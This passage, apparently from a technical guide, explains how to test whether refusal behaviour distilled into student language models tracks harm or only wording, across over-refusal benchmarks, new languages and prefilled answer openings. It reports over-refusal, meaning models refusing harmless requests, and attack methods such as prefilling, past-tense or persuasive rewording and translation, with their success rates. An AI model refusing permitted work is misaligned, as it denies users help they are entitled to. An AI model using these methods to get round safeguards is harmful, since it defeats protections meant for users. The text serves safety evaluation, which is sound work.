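The requests in the four cells should differ in harm and wording but in as little else as possible. The most obvious risk is a difference in topic, because a student could separate chemistry questions from cookery questions without any notion of harm. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) compared 100 harmful requests from JailbreakBench with 100 harmless ones on matching themes. Three of the four models tested refused 92% to 95% of the harmful requests and 10% to 16% of the harmless ones. The fourth, a Mistral model, refused 38% and 1%, and its gap was smaller because it refused so little. Repeating the comparison moved the gap by 1 to 6 points, so a difference of that size between a student and its template control is weak evidence.

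*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) matches requests on more than topic, pairing harmful requests with harmless ones that have almost the same sentence structure. It also uses a series of five requests built on one task, in which the user's intention becomes steadily worse while the form changes as little as possible. A student that has internalised the guardrail should refuse more often at each step. A student that relies on keywords would instead show a sudden jump in refusals where an alarming word first appears, or no rise if none does.

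Harmful requests in plain words are the hardest to write. Zhang and colleagues, in their study of single words, could replace the most alarming word in only 64% of harmful requests. For about a quarter of the requests, no word had the same meaning without the association with harm, and the rest failed other checks. If a tester leaves these requests out of only the plain cell, the plain and alarming cells will contain different harms, and part of the apparent wording effect will come from that difference. The tester should instead remove any seed that has no acceptable plain version from all four cells and report how many seeds were removed. The result then covers only harms that a user can describe in plain words.

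### What over-refusal benchmarks can add

Public benchmarks contain many prompts for the harmless, alarming cell. The best known is XSTest, which pairs safe requests with unsafe ones of similar structure. A typical safe request asks how to kill a program that has stopped responding. XSTest has become less useful because many models now pass it. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) reports that Llama-3-8B refused 4.22% of XSTest's safe requests and Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.44%. *Door-in-the-Face Requests* tested six models on ten public benchmarks and found that the classic over-refusal sets were close to saturated.

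A good score on XSTest does not carry over to other sets. OR-Bench's hard set has 1,319 requests that look toxic but are meant to be harmless. Qwen3.5-4B, one of the eight models in the study of single words, refused 89% of them. Some of the gap between benchmarks reflects how close their requests come to real harm. Some may reflect training, because XSTest has been public since 2023 and developers can train on similar requests.

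Over-refusal results depend little on the choice of judge. In *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff*, over-refusal scores from different judges correlated at 0.990, while harmful compliance scores for borderline answers correlated at only 0.356. The harmless half of the two-by-two test is therefore probably scored more accurately than the harmful half.

Harmless requests that resemble the student's training data are the most likely to expose a refusal template. Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, made such requests by removing the harmful part of each harmful training request. For example, a request for help with a fake testimonial video became a request for help with a video. They then trained a version of Llama 3 without guardrails on the original harmful requests, paired with refusals and mixed with harmless examples. Its refusal rate on the stripped requests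 rose from 3.6% to 71.4%. As the researchers reworded these requests to be less and less like the training text, the rate fell to 70.6%, then 64.3%, then 45.4%.

If a student has memorised refusals, it should refuse less often as requests become less like its training examples. But resemblance cannot explain all of these refusals. In the main comparison by Xue and colleagues, a model trained on refusals and general-purpose harmless examples also refused 96% of a set of school mathematics problems, which have nothing in common with harmful requests. Replacing the general-purpose examples with 248 made from the harmless remainders cut this to 1%. The same change cut refusals of JailbreakBench's harmless requests from 96% to 56%, but raised compliance on one harmful benchmark from about 1% to 8%. These percentages are approximate because the researchers scored refusals by phrase matching. Testers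 can still use the procedure to fill the harmless cells with requests that suit a particular student.

### What a stock refusal teaches

*Refuse without Refusal* (Kim and Kim, 2026) provides the clearest evidence that refusal templates cause over-refusal. Kim and Kim split the answers in a safety dataset into a stock refusal, such as an apology, and a rationale that explains what is wrong with the request. They trained models on the same requests with the refusal, the rationale or both. Each model's training set had 256 safety examples and 1,024 ordinary instructions with answers. The four main models were pretrained bases with 7 to 9 billion parameters, from the Llama, Mistral, Gemma and Qwen families. Using base models kept earlier safety training from affecting the comparison.

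The table shows the share of requests that Llama-3.1-8B fulfilled after each kind of training. AdvBench and MaliciousInstruct contain harmful requests, while OKTest and the safe part of XSTest contain harmless requests with alarming words.

| Safety answers in training | AdvBench | MaliciousInstruct | XSTest, safe | OKTest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stock refusal, then rationale | 2% | 2% | 39% | 41% |
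| Stock refusal only | 3% | 2% | 48% | 44% |
| Rationale only | 2% | 6% | 71% | 60% |
| Rationale that names the requested act | 4% | 5% | 80% | 72% |
| Neutral opening, then rationale | 2% | 4% | 44% | 46% |
| Varied refusals, then rationale | 2% | 2% | 55% | 55% |

Removing the stock refusals from the Llama model's training data, leaving only the rationales, raised its compliance with XSTest's safe requests from 39% to 71%. Compliance with harmful requests stayed at 2% on AdvBench and rose from 2% to 6% on MaliciousInstruct. The other three base models showed the same pattern, with gains of 24 to 28 points on XSTest. On AdvBench alone, the two Llama models would have looked identical, although the one trained with stock refusals refused twice as many safe requests.

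The rise on MaliciousInstruct may be smaller than it looks. The main judge was Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct. When Kim and Kim used GPT-5.1 instead, the rate rose from 0% to 2% on MaliciousInstruct and fell from 2% to 0% on AdvBench. On four benchmarks that include disguised harmful requests, the Llama model trained on stock refusals alone did worst, complying 25% of the time on average, compared with 20% for the one trained on rationales alone and 21% for the one trained on both.

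Adding a rationale after a stock refusal did not reduce over-refusal. Llama-3.1-8B fulfilled 39% of safe XSTest requests after training on both parts, compared with 48% after training on the stock refusal alone. A likely reason is that the first few words determine whether a model trained on both refuses, before it generates any reasons. Moving the stock refusal to the end of the answer raised the figure from 39% to 60%, which supports this. In distillation, a teacher's detailed explanations may therefore teach a student little if they all follow the same apology.

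Repetition itself also makes models refuse more safe requests. When the researchers put the same polite phrase in front of every rationale, models complied with only 44% of safe XSTest requests, although the phrase expressed no refusal. Replacing the stock refusal with 15 different ones raised compliance to 55%, still well below the 71% for rationales alone. Length does not seem to be the cause, because models trained on rationales cut to one sentence, about as long as stock refusals, still fulfilled far more safe requests.

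Kim and Kim also tried to attach a refusal to a single word. They trained a separate model for each of five keywords (drug, kill, money, steal and shoot), using the same 256 harmful requests. In each model's training data, the stock refusal appeared only in the roughly 51 answers to requests that contained its keyword, and the other answers gave only a rationale. Each model then answered 50 harmless requests for every keyword.

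For each of the five keywords, the model trained to associate that keyword with the stock refusal fulfilled the fewest harmless requests containing it. For "shoot", that model fulfilled 72% of the requests, compared with 88% for a model trained on rationales alone. For "money", the figures were 36% and 60%, but the four models trained on other keywords also dropped, to an average of 42%, so only 6 of the 24 points are specific to the keyword. Across the five keywords, the gap between the keyword's own model and the average of the other four was 6 to 17 points, with a mean of 11. With 50 requests per keyword, a 6-point difference is only three requests, so the result is convincing mainly because the difference is in the same direction for all five keywords.

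The researchers also measured which words in a harmless request most affected the model's choice of its first token. They blanked out one word at a time, then sorted the most influential words by hand. In the model trained on stock refusals and rationales, 61% of the most influential words on XSTest were risky words and another 30% carried little meaning. In the model trained on rationales alone, 99% mattered to the meaning of the request.

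These experiments cover only part of the two-by-two test. They show that training on stock refusals makes models refuse harmless requests with alarming words, but they have no matched set of harmful requests in plain words. The researchers also did not distil refusals from a chosen teacher. A developer can still use the experiments as a guide to building useful controls, by training separate students on the teacher's full refusals, the rationales alone and the stock sentences alone, then comparing them on all four cells.

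### Evidence that refusals can follow harm

Conventional safety training can also produce refusals that depend mainly on harm. In *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, Kwon (2026) ran a two-by-two test that varied harm and alarming wording, with 120 requests in each cell. Kwon fixed the list of alarming words and the labels before looking at the results. Qwen2.5-1.5B, a released chat model, refused all the harmful requests, whether their wording was alarming or plain. It also refused 59% of the harmless requests with alarming wording and 8% of those with plain wording. By the formulas above, its harm effect was about 67 points and its wording effect about 26.

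Harmful requests were refused 100% of the time both with and without alarming words, so the test could not show whether wording affected those refusals. Kwon therefore repeated it on SmolLM2, a model that refuses less. SmolLM2 refused 66% of harmful requests with alarming words and 59% of those without, a difference of 7 points. It refused 12% of harmless requests with alarming words, which puts the harm effect 47 points above the wording effect.

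The 51-point gap between Qwen's two harmless cells is an upper limit on the effect of alarming words there, because the requests also differed in style. The alarming ones came from XSTest and the plain ones from Alpaca, a set of everyday instructions. The harmful requests all came from AdvBench, so the comparison between alarming and plain requests is cleaner for them. But AdvBench requests have a recognisable style even when they contain no word from Kwon's list, and a student trained on similar requests could refuse all of them because of that style. Testing the student on plain harmful requests from another source would show whether it does.

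A student can also learn from an over-refusing teacher without copying that fault. In *SafeSteer*, Li, An and colleagues (2026) made a teacher from each of four chat models by adding a refusal direction to its activations at every token. The teachers refused nearly everything, including 96.5% to 100% of 805 harmless requests. Each student started as the same chat model without the added direction. It trained on its own answers to 100 harmful requests, learning to match the teacher's probabilities for 50 tokens associated with refusing. After training, the students refused 1.2% to 4.0% of the harmless requests, compared with 1.4% to 2.2% before.

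The students could not have learned from these teachers which requests were harmful, because the teachers refused both kinds. They most likely kept a distinction that the starting models had learned in their own safety training and that the narrow training signal barely changed. Kim and Kim started from pretrained base models and trained on whole answers, which may be why their students over-refused so much more. Llama-3-8B also had little change to spread, as its average harmful compliance on seven benchmarks fell only from 3.75% to 3.54%, though Qwen2.5-7B's fell from 4.59% to 1.48%.

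The 805 harmless requests were ordinary, such as a question about cleaning a showerhead, so they belong in the harmless, plain cell. Even the template learner in the invented example refused only 3% of requests in that cell. It is still unknown whether the *SafeSteer* students would also answer harmless requests that contain alarming words. A tester could find out by running all four cells on both the student and its starting model.

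## Testing languages and topics missing from the training data

A student model may distinguish harmful requests from ones that only sound alarming when the material is familiar, but still fail on material its training data never covered. To measure this, a tester uses prompts progressively further from the training data and records how quickly the student's refusal rate falls.

### Building a series of distances

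The series builds on the three test sets described earlier: new variants of training seeds, new seeds, and new harm categories. The first addition is new wording, which keeps the training seeds but rewrites them in styles absent from the training set. A new language is one that appears nowhere in the distillation data. A multi-turn request spreads a harmful aim over a conversation, while the training data pair each refusal with a single request. (The chat template can change too, which matters for the combined verdict.)

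Each step away from the training data should change as little as possible. Translating the training seeds changes only the language, while translating new seeds changes the content as well. If a student refuses the translated training seeds but fulfils the translated new ones, its refusals of particular requests have transferred to the new language without a general rule about harm.

Translating the requests is difficult because language models often refuse to translate harmful text. In *How I Aligned Your Model*, Neuwinger, Yukhymenko and Schlag (2026) replaced the words that made each request harmful with labelled slots, translated the rest, and filled the slots in the target language. They also filled the same slots with harmless words to create a harmless counterpart to each harmful request. They expanded 2,500 seeds into 44 languages, reserving everything derived from 500 of those seeds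 for testing, and built a second test set in 60 languages from 200 other seeds. Fluent speakers who checked a sample agreed with 91% of the harmful labels but only 65% of the harmless ones, so tests using the harmless counterparts probably overstate over-refusal.

Some slots also received local groups, institutions and events. When the wording stayed fixed, models failed about equally often on the local and generic versions, but fewer than half of the harmful behaviours found with either version were found with both. Of the failures found with only one version, about 45% were found only with the local one, so a test made only of translated English requests would miss them.

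These prompts are all single-turn. For the multi-turn step, a tester can spread the new seeds over several turns and build harmless conversations of the same length and structure for comparison, since a long conversation may itself change how often a student refuses. The judge should score every answer, because the student may give harmful help before the last turn.

### Comparing the student's drop with those of other models

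The table below extends the earlier hypothetical example. It gives the share of harmful requests that each model refuses.

| Test set | Teacher | Distilled student | Student before distillation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training seeds, familiar wording | 98% | 97% | 62% |
| Training seeds, new wording | 98% | 93% | 61% |
| New seeds | 97% | 85% | 58% |
| New harm category | 95% | 71% | 57% |
| New seeds, new language | 93% | 52% | 40% |
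| New seeds, multi-turn | 88% | 66% | 49% |

Some requests are harder for every model, so the tester subtracts the teacher's drop from the student's:

excess drop = (student's drop from familiar wording) − (teacher's drop from familiar wording)

The student loses 31 points on multi-turn requests and the teacher loses 10, so the student's excess drop is 21 points. On the new category, the student loses 26 points and the teacher loses 3, an excess drop of 23. With 100 independent requests in each set, each excess drop has a 95% margin of error of 11 or 12 points, so these results don't show which is the bigger problem. The excess drop in the new language is clearly larger, at 40 points.

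Before distillation, the student's refusal rate was already 22 points lower in the new language than on familiar wording, so much of its 45-point drop after distillation may reflect a weakness it had from the start. Distillation raised the refusal rate by 35 points on familiar wording and by 12 in the new language, so about a third of the gain carried over to the new language. If the tester has also trained a student on the same data without refusals, that student is the better baseline for this calculation.

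The starting model needs testing in every language because models are not always safest in English. Neuwinger and colleagues found that Olmo-3.1-32B fulfilled none of 200 harmful requests in English but 13.7% of the translated versions. Llama-3.3-70B fulfilled 13.0% in English and 5.3% in translation.

A large drop can also mislead when there is no comparison model. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested classifiers that screen requests. The accuracy of Qwen3Guard-8B fell from 91.0% on published benchmark prompts to 33.8% on 145 newly written ones. Training on the published prompts could produce such a gap, but the new prompts were also harder because they hid the harm in professional-sounding contexts. Testing a classifier that had never trained on the published prompts would help separate the two explanations.

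### Separating failure to refuse from failure to understand

Harmful compliance can vary widely between languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) reports compliance rates for Qwen2.5-14B of 4.9% in English, 24.7% in Belarusian, 61.5% in Yoruba, 87.9% in Bashkir and 92.0% in Tajik. These rates count every answer that was not a refusal, including broken or irrelevant text, so the model rarely refused in Tajik but may have given dangerous help less than 92% of the time. A stricter measure, attack success, gave 16% for Belarusian.

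A comprehension check measures how well the model handles harmless requests in the same language as the harmful ones. *Who Bridges Safety?* (Miao, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example in which a model correctly answers a general-knowledge question but also fulfils a harmful request in the same language. It also reports results on MultiJail, a set of harmful requests in ten languages, where Llama-3.1-8B gave unsafe answers to 14.6% of requests in English and 52.4% in Korean. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) tested the same model on Global MMLU, a multiple-choice knowledge test. The model scored 65.9% in English and 48.2% in Korean, compared with about 25% for guessing. It understands a good deal of Korean, so poor comprehension does not explain most of its unsafe answers in that language.

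General knowledge questions can show that a student model knows a language, but not that it understood a particular request. The harmless version of a template is a closer check, because a student that gives a relevant answer to it can probably read the harmful version too. Asking the student to translate the harmful request would be more direct, but a refusal would not show whether it understood the request.

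Poor comprehension can also make a student look safe. Suppose that in some language 80% of a model's answers are incoherent before distillation, 15% are refusals and 5% are harmful. After distillation, the figures are 60%, 28% and 12%. Harmful compliance has more than doubled, but among coherent answers it has risen only from 25% to 30%, so most of the increase comes from the student's better command of the language. The tester should repeat this comparison on requests that both versions answered coherently, because the newly coherent answers may concern different harms.

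Tests should also check the language of the reply. Krasnodębska and colleagues found that training an 8-billion-parameter model on English refusals alone cut the share of replies in the user's language by nearly 40% for German, Czech, Slovak and Slovenian. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b almost always refused in English with one fixed sentence, whatever the language of the request. Although its replies were as uniform as a refusal template, it refused harmful requests across languages, with harmful compliance at or below 2% in all 12 tested.

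### An experiment with a teacher's refusals in ten languages

In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety*, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether distilling refusals makes students safer across languages. They sent o1-mini, an OpenAI reasoning model from 2024, 28,190 prompts on harmful or sensitive subjects in ten languages. They then trained three released chat models on its answers and tested them on MultiJail's 3,150 requests. GPT-4o labelled each response safe, unsafe or invalid (incoherent or irrelevant).

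The table gives the share of unsafe answers, which was 3.1% for the teacher. The last column comes from a follow-up in which the students trained only on the teacher's simple refusals.

| Student | Before distillation | After distillation | Range over repeated runs | Simple refusals only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-2-2B | 5.0% | 21.6% | 18.8–21.6% | 12.0% |
| Qwen3-8B | 5.7% | 8.3% | 8.2–8.9% | 4.0% |
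| Llama-3-8B | 12.5% | 13.9% | 11.7–13.9% | 5.9% |

Gemma and Qwen clearly became less safe. Llama's increase in unsafe answers was not statistically significant, and three of its four runs ended slightly below the starting rate. But the share of safe answers in those three runs fell too, from 77.3% to about 71%, because more answers were invalid. Three larger students, with 12 to 14 billion parameters, also gave more unsafe answers after distillation, by 0.85 to 8.43 points.

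Six of MultiJail's ten languages were missing from the training data: Italian, Vietnamese, Korean, Thai, Swahili and Javanese. Zhang and colleagues discuss only the last two as missing. The published averages for high-, medium- and low-resource languages each combine one training language with two new ones. So we can't tell from Gemma's increases of 14.0, 18.6 and 18.1 points in these groups whether it did worse in new languages. Comparing the four training languages with the six new ones would show this.

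MultiJail's requests also come from a different dataset and cover 18 types of harm, compared with 14 in the training set. The main results therefore come from prompts that differ from the training data in several ways. A test on unused prompts from the original dataset, in the ten training languages, would show whether the students had learned the teacher's refusals even for prompts similar to those they were trained on.

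Qwen's Swahili results show why comprehension matters. Before distillation, 87% of its answers were invalid. After distillation, that share fell by about 10 points and the share of unsafe answers rose by a similar amount. Qwen had become more fluent without refusing more, so the rise in unsafe answers is weak evidence that it lost a guardrail. In Javanese, by contrast, Llama's invalid answers halved and its safe answers increased by 77%.

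### Three explanations for the unsafe students

Zhang and colleagues' first explanation is that o1-mini often gave borderline answers, which are safe but discuss the sensitive subject at length. A model judge classified 33.1% of the training answers as borderline, 57.2% as simple refusals and 9.7% as neither. After training on the simple refusals alone, Llama and Qwen gave fewer unsafe answers than before distillation. Gemma still gave more, but the increase shrank from 16.6 points to 7.0.

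This follow-up supports the explanation but changes several things at once. It also dropped the "neither" answers, which include invalid text and any cases where the teacher fulfilled a harmful request. The training set shrank by 43% and lost the prompts that had drawn borderline answers. Removing the same number of examples at random, and separately removing only the "neither" group, would show which change mattered.

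The follow-up students may also have learned a refusal template. In Kim and Kim's experiments, training on uniform refusals caused heavy over-refusal, even though compliance with harmful requests stayed low. Zhang and colleagues did not measure over-refusal, so the fall in unsafe answers could come from better recognition of harm or from refusing more requests of all kinds. Testing each language with harmless prompts that closely resemble the harmful ones would help distinguish the two.

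The second explanation is that the students copied and amplified the teacher's own failures. The teacher gave unsafe answers to about 98 of the 3,150 test requests, and Gemma did so on about 681 after distillation. Even if Gemma failed wherever its teacher did, at least 583 of its failures were on requests that the teacher handled safely. Unsafe answers in the training data could still have amplified the teacher's failures, but the study does not isolate their effect.

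The third is catastrophic forgetting, in which new training erases earlier abilities. All three students lost accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. Llama lost 7.8 points and Gemma 7.6, but only Gemma became much less safe. After training on simple refusals alone, Llama scored even lower in mathematics but gave less than half as many unsafe answers as before distillation. General forgetting probably occurred, but it does not explain which students became unsafe.

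All three students had also been through safety training before distillation. A rise in unsafe answers may therefore mean that the teacher's refusals failed to transfer, that the new training overwrote refusals the student already had, or both. Training a pretrained base model on the same data would measure transfer in a model with far less refusal behaviour to overwrite. Training the chat model on the same data with the refusals removed would show how much the other answers weaken its existing guardrail.

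Neuwinger and colleagues made part of this comparison by training both the base and chat versions of Apertus-8B on refusals and harmless answers written by a Gemma model, together with general instructions. On the 60-language test, the base version ended with 3.3% harmful compliance and 13.5% over-refusal, and the chat version with 3.0% and 13.4%. The near-identical results suggest that the new data largely determined how both versions behaved, regardless of any earlier safety training in the chat version.

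### When refusals do reach new languages

In the same study, training on 44 languages reduced harmful compliance nearly as much in other languages as in those 44. The researchers conclude that the models had not simply memorised behaviour for particular languages. That is plausible, but a student that refuses more of everything would produce the same pattern. After the first stage of training, Olmo-3-7B's harmful compliance fell from 21.5% to 4.3%, while its over-refusal rose from 2.7% to 28.4%. Further training on preferences between its own answers reduced over-refusal to 19.8%.

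Krasnodębska and colleagues reduced the overwriting problem by starting from Llama models that others had modified to remove refusals. They trained these models on 2,889 English examples to prefer a refusal over a harmful answer. The 70-billion-parameter model's harmful compliance fell from 81.1% to 0.05% in English and from 73.3% to 19.8% in Slovenian, which was absent from the new training. Most of the refusal behaviour carried over to Slovenian, although harmful compliance remained much higher there than in English. Because the models had safety training before their refusals were removed, the English examples may have revived an old mechanism instead of building a new one.

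The same researchers trained separate 8-billion-parameter models on one language each. The model trained on English complied with 6.2% of harmful requests in Latvian, while the model trained on Latvian complied with 35.0% in English. The model trained on Spanish complied with 1.9% in Portuguese and 23.8% in Latvian. Refusal transfers better between related languages, but it also depends on which language of a pair the student trained on, so a tester can't rank new languages by family resemblance alone. *The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (2026) suggests, from correlational evidence, that transfer may be poor because harmful prompts in low-resource languages connect only weakly to the internal patterns that models associate with harm in English.

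### Defences trained on variants of known attacks

Requests can also differ from the training data by using a new kind of disguise. In *Rapid Response*, Peng, Michael and colleagues (2024) took one successful example from each of six attack strategies and had a language model generate about 1,000 variants per strategy. They then trained a classifier to block such requests before they reached the chat model. Averaged over three chat models, the classifier cut attack success by 99.6% on the observed strategies and by 93.6% on altered forms of them.

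The two reductions leave 0.4% and 6.4% of the original attack success, a sixteenfold difference. The altered forms belong to the same six strategies, so they correspond to new wording in the series above and don't show how the classifier would handle a strategy missing from its training data.

Wang, Qin and colleagues (2025), in *Leveraging Reasoning with Guidelines to Elicit and Utilize Knowledge*, report results for familiar and unfamiliar requests separately. They started with the pretrained Llama-3.1-8B, which had no earlier chat training to overwrite, and trained it on GPT-4o's refusals of plain harmful requests, mixed with helpful answers. The table shows the model's compliance with harmful requests after training on a small and a large dataset.

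| Type of request | 800 harmful examples | 5,000 harmful examples |
|---|---|---|
| Plain harmful requests (trained) | 7.5% | 3.5% |
| Published jailbreak prompts | 31.5% | 45.5% |
| Encoded requests | 50.0% | 58.0% |
| Past-tense requests | 66.0% | 50.0% |
| Persuasive requests | 84.0% | 92.0% |

The larger set made the student safer on the trained type and less safe on three of the four others. The number of helpful examples also grew, from 2,500 to 30,000, so the extra refusals may not be why the student became less safe on those three. Still, a student that looks nearly perfect on plain requests failed on half of those merely reworded in the past tense. GPT-4o's results on the same requests would show how much of this failure the student could have avoided by copying its teacher exactly.

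Wang and colleagues argue that the student has the knowledge to refuse but does not use it consistently. When they sampled 64 answers per request and counted only the safest, harmful compliance on persuasive requests fell from 92% to 32%. But a student that refused a request just 3% of the time would have about an 86% chance of refusing at least once in 64 attempts. The result therefore shows that the student can sometimes refuse these requests, which falls well short of an internalised guardrail.

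More varied training data can help against some attacks and not others. In *Forewarned is Forearmed*, Liu, Sheng and colleagues (2025) generated disguised requests designed to differ from earlier training data and trained models to refuse them. Llama-3.1-8B's harmful compliance fell from 76% to 4% on the GPTFuzzer attack, but only from 100% to 78% on ReNeLLM. Training on Anthropic's older preference data instead reduced it to 34% on GPTFuzzer and 30% on ReNeLLM. Averaged over all five attacks in the study, compliance was almost equal, at 17.6% with the new data and 16.8% with Anthropic's, although the two training sets protect against different attacks.

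*AttentionSwitch* (2026) reports much broader transfer from a method that selects and rescales attention heads, the components that move information between tokens. Training on plain harmful requests alone gave an average attack rejection rate of 96.4%, compared with 96.6% for training on three attack families together. Over-refusal was about 10% in both cases. The method may strengthen distinctions that the model already makes, which would explain why it needs so few kinds of example. But its averages pool several kinds of attack, which could hide a low rate on one family. A tester can avoid this by training a separate copy of the model with each family left out and reporting that copy's result on the missing family alone.

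## Testing refusals after the answer has already begun

In a prefilling test, the tester fixes the first tokens of the student's answer and lets the student continue, whereas rewording, translation and new topics change the request. A student whose refusals depend on harm should be able to stop partway through a harmful answer, but one that has learned only a stock refusal opening may continue because the point where it would use that opening has passed.

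### Why refusal gathers in the opening words

A language model chooses each token given the request and every token before it, so the probability of a whole answer is a product:

P(answer) = P(token 1 | request) × P(token 2 | request, token 1) × …

Training can make a harmful answer very unlikely by lowering only the probability of its first token. Suppose safety training cuts this probability from 0.5 to 0.001 and leaves the conditional probabilities of the later tokens unchanged. The full answer becomes 500 times less likely, but if someone supplies the first token, the rest is exactly as likely as it was before the training.

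Starting an answer with a refusal can make even a model without safety training refuse. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, gave 330 harmful requests to base models that had no safety training. Llama-2-7B produced harmful answers to 68.6% of them and Gemma-7B to 85.4%. When the researchers started each answer with a short refusal, the most effective of the five they tried cut these rates to 2.1% and 1.0%. The models had already learned from ordinary text that a refusal usually continues as a refusal. Safety training can therefore make a model look safe just by making such an opening likely. The researchers called this shallow safety alignment, and most later work on the subject builds on their paper.

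Ordinary training also tends to settle on this shortcut. During training, the push on each correct token's score is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model already gives that token. A first token with p = 0.05 gets a push of 0.95, while a later token with p = 0.98 gets 0.02. In *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment*, Lyu, Cai and colleagues (2026) measured p in two Llama base models along 256 refusals and 256 harmful answers. In both kinds of text, p rose sharply after the first few tokens. They also proved that if later probabilities are close enough to 1, safety training changes mainly the early positions. The measured values levelled off at around 0.5, so the proof describes a tendency in real models, not a strict limit.

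Training data seldom correct the problem. Qi and colleagues point out that people do not naturally write examples in which an assistant begins a harmful answer and then refuses. A model trained on its own answers rarely produces such examples either, once it has learned to refuse from the first word. Distillation on a teacher's sampled refusals has the same gap, because those refusals also start at the first word.

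Training on the teacher's probabilities can change the order in which a student learns the parts of an answer. In on-policy distillation, the student writes the answers and trains to match the teacher's probabilities on them. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, found that students usually match early positions sooner if the training compares the two models one token at a time. If it compares whole sequences, students tend to match later positions first, and may favour openings that the teacher would rarely choose if the two models agree on what follows. A Qwen3-1.7B student trained on whole sequences refused nearly all of a set of harmless requests, although its Qwen3-8B teacher refused only 17.5% of them. Such a student could pass a prefilling test just by refusing everything.

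### Measuring the change at each position

The first measurement shows where in an answer safety training has changed a model. The tester takes harmful requests with harmful answers already written, feeds the same text to the trained model and its base, and compares their predictions at each position t:

d(t) = average of D( P_trained(· | request, first t − 1 answer tokens) ‖ P_base(· | same text) )

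D is the KL divergence defined earlier, and the average is over all request–answer pairs. Qi and colleagues found that d(t) was far higher over the first few tokens than later in Llama and Gemma chat models. A template control should show the same early peak. A student that has also learned to stop a harmful answer should have raised values at later tokens too.

A student distilled without refusals is a better baseline for a distilled student than the pretrained base model, for the same reason as in the earlier comparisons. The two models being compared need the same vocabulary, which often rules out comparing the student directly with its teacher.

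A high value shows that the predictions changed, but not that they became safer, since a new writing style would also raise it. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) uses a more direct measure, which is how strongly training suppresses each token of an unsafe answer. Training in stages produced about three times as much total suppression as standard preference training. Between token positions 20 and 100, average suppression rose from 3.3 to 9.0 on the paper's scale. The models trained in stages also resisted prefilling better.

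### Plotting harmful compliance against the fixed opening

In the second, behavioural measurement, the tester fixes the first k tokens of a harmful answer, lets the model finish it, and records the harmful compliance rate for several values of k. The rate at k = 0 is the ordinary benchmark result. For Llama-2-7B-Chat, Qi and colleagues measured rates of 42.1% with 5 fixed tokens, 51.5% with 10, 56.1% with 20 and 57.0% with 40, so most of the increase came from the first five.

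The hypothetical figures below continue the earlier example. The requests are variants of the training seeds. The teacher, the student and the template control look almost identical on these requests when they write their own openings.

| Fixed tokens | Teacher | Distilled student | Template control | Student distilled without refusals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 3% | 3% | 50% |
| 5 | 6% | 28% | 46% | 66% |
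| 20 | 12% | 49% | 68% | 74% |
| 100 | 25% | 70% | 77% | 78% |

The student distilled without refusals also complies more as the opening gets longer, because a longer opening makes any model more likely to continue in the same vein. Subtracting the student's curve from this one gives the protection that the teacher's refusals still provide at each length:

protection(k) = H_without refusals(k) − H_student(k)

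H is the harmful compliance rate. The student's protection is 47 points with no fixed tokens, 38 with 5, 25 with 20 and 8 with 100. The template control also starts at 47 points but drops to 20, 6 and 1 at the same lengths. With 100 independent requests, the 95% margin of error on each difference is 12 or 13 points at lengths of 5 tokens or more. The student therefore has clear protection at 20 tokens, where the control has no measurable protection. At 100 tokens, the student's true protection could be zero.

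The teacher's curve shows how much refusal depth the student could have copied. This teacher reaches only 25% at 100 tokens, so the student has lost much of that depth. Other teachers are weaker. *Any-Depth Alignment* (Zhang, Estornell and colleagues, 2025) reports that Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 (2025) refused fewer than 25% of harmful requests after a 100-token opening. A student of that model could fail at 100 tokens without having lost anything in distillation. Some teachers are available only through an interface that does not let users set the opening of the answer. For these, the comparison has to rely on the template control and the student distilled without refusals.

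Several details can distort the curve. Models divide text into tokens differently, so every model should receive the same opening text, even if the token counts differ slightly. The judge should see the whole answer but score only what the model added, because the fixed opening may already contain harmful material. Each harmful request needs a harmless counterpart with an opening of the same length.

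A missing refusal is especially easy to mistake for compliance in these tests. In one check, Kwon made the model begin its answers to harmful requests with the opening of a harmless piece of writing. The model almost never refused, but none of its answers contained harmful instructions. An opening that agreed to the request also suppressed refusals, and 47% of those answers contained harmful instructions.

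A tester can also get a limited measure of refusal without generating harmful answers. *Scaling Model-Generated Distillation Data Can Make Latent Teacher Traits More Recoverable* (2026) compares the probabilities that a model gives to a set of short refusal openings and a set of short non-refusal openings. The same comparison works after the first k tokens of an answer have been fixed. Like phrase matching, however, it favours students that refuse in stock phrases.

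### What recovery training teaches

If models fail after a harmful opening because they have never seen one followed by a refusal, adding such examples should help. Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat further on 256 harmful requests, each with a harmful answer and a refusal. Half of the time, the refusal came at the start. Otherwise it came after the first k tokens of the harmful answer, with k drawn at random from 1 to 100. The training minimised

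0.2 × average of [−log P(refusal | request, first k harmful tokens)] + 0.8 × average of [−log P(original answer | harmless request)]

The second term keeps the model's answers to harmless requests close to what they were. When the first 5 to 40 tokens of the answer were fixed, harmful compliance fell from 42–57% to 3–5%. It also fell from 36.5% to 18.4% under an attack that adds an optimised string of characters to the request, although the training included no such strings. This second result is better evidence of a broader guardrail, because the prefilling test used only opening lengths the model had trained on.

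Zhang and colleagues tested how far the protection reaches by using openings of up to 2,500 tokens. At 500 tokens, models with recovery training still refused about 40% of the time, while ordinary chat models almost never refused. The researchers concluded that models with recovery training still fail, but only after longer openings. The gain also disappeared quickly when they trained a model further on harmless instructions. The refusal rates are approximate because the researchers measured them by matching phrases in only the 50 tokens after each opening.

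Both the position and the length of the interruption matter. Lyu and colleagues began an answer with part of a refusal, switched to a short harmful passage at a random point, and let the model continue. They compared three further-trained versions of Llama-2-7B-Chat. The table gives the range of harmful compliance for passages of 25 to 100 tokens.

| Further training | Harmful passage at the start | Harmful passage partway through a refusal |
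|---|---|---|
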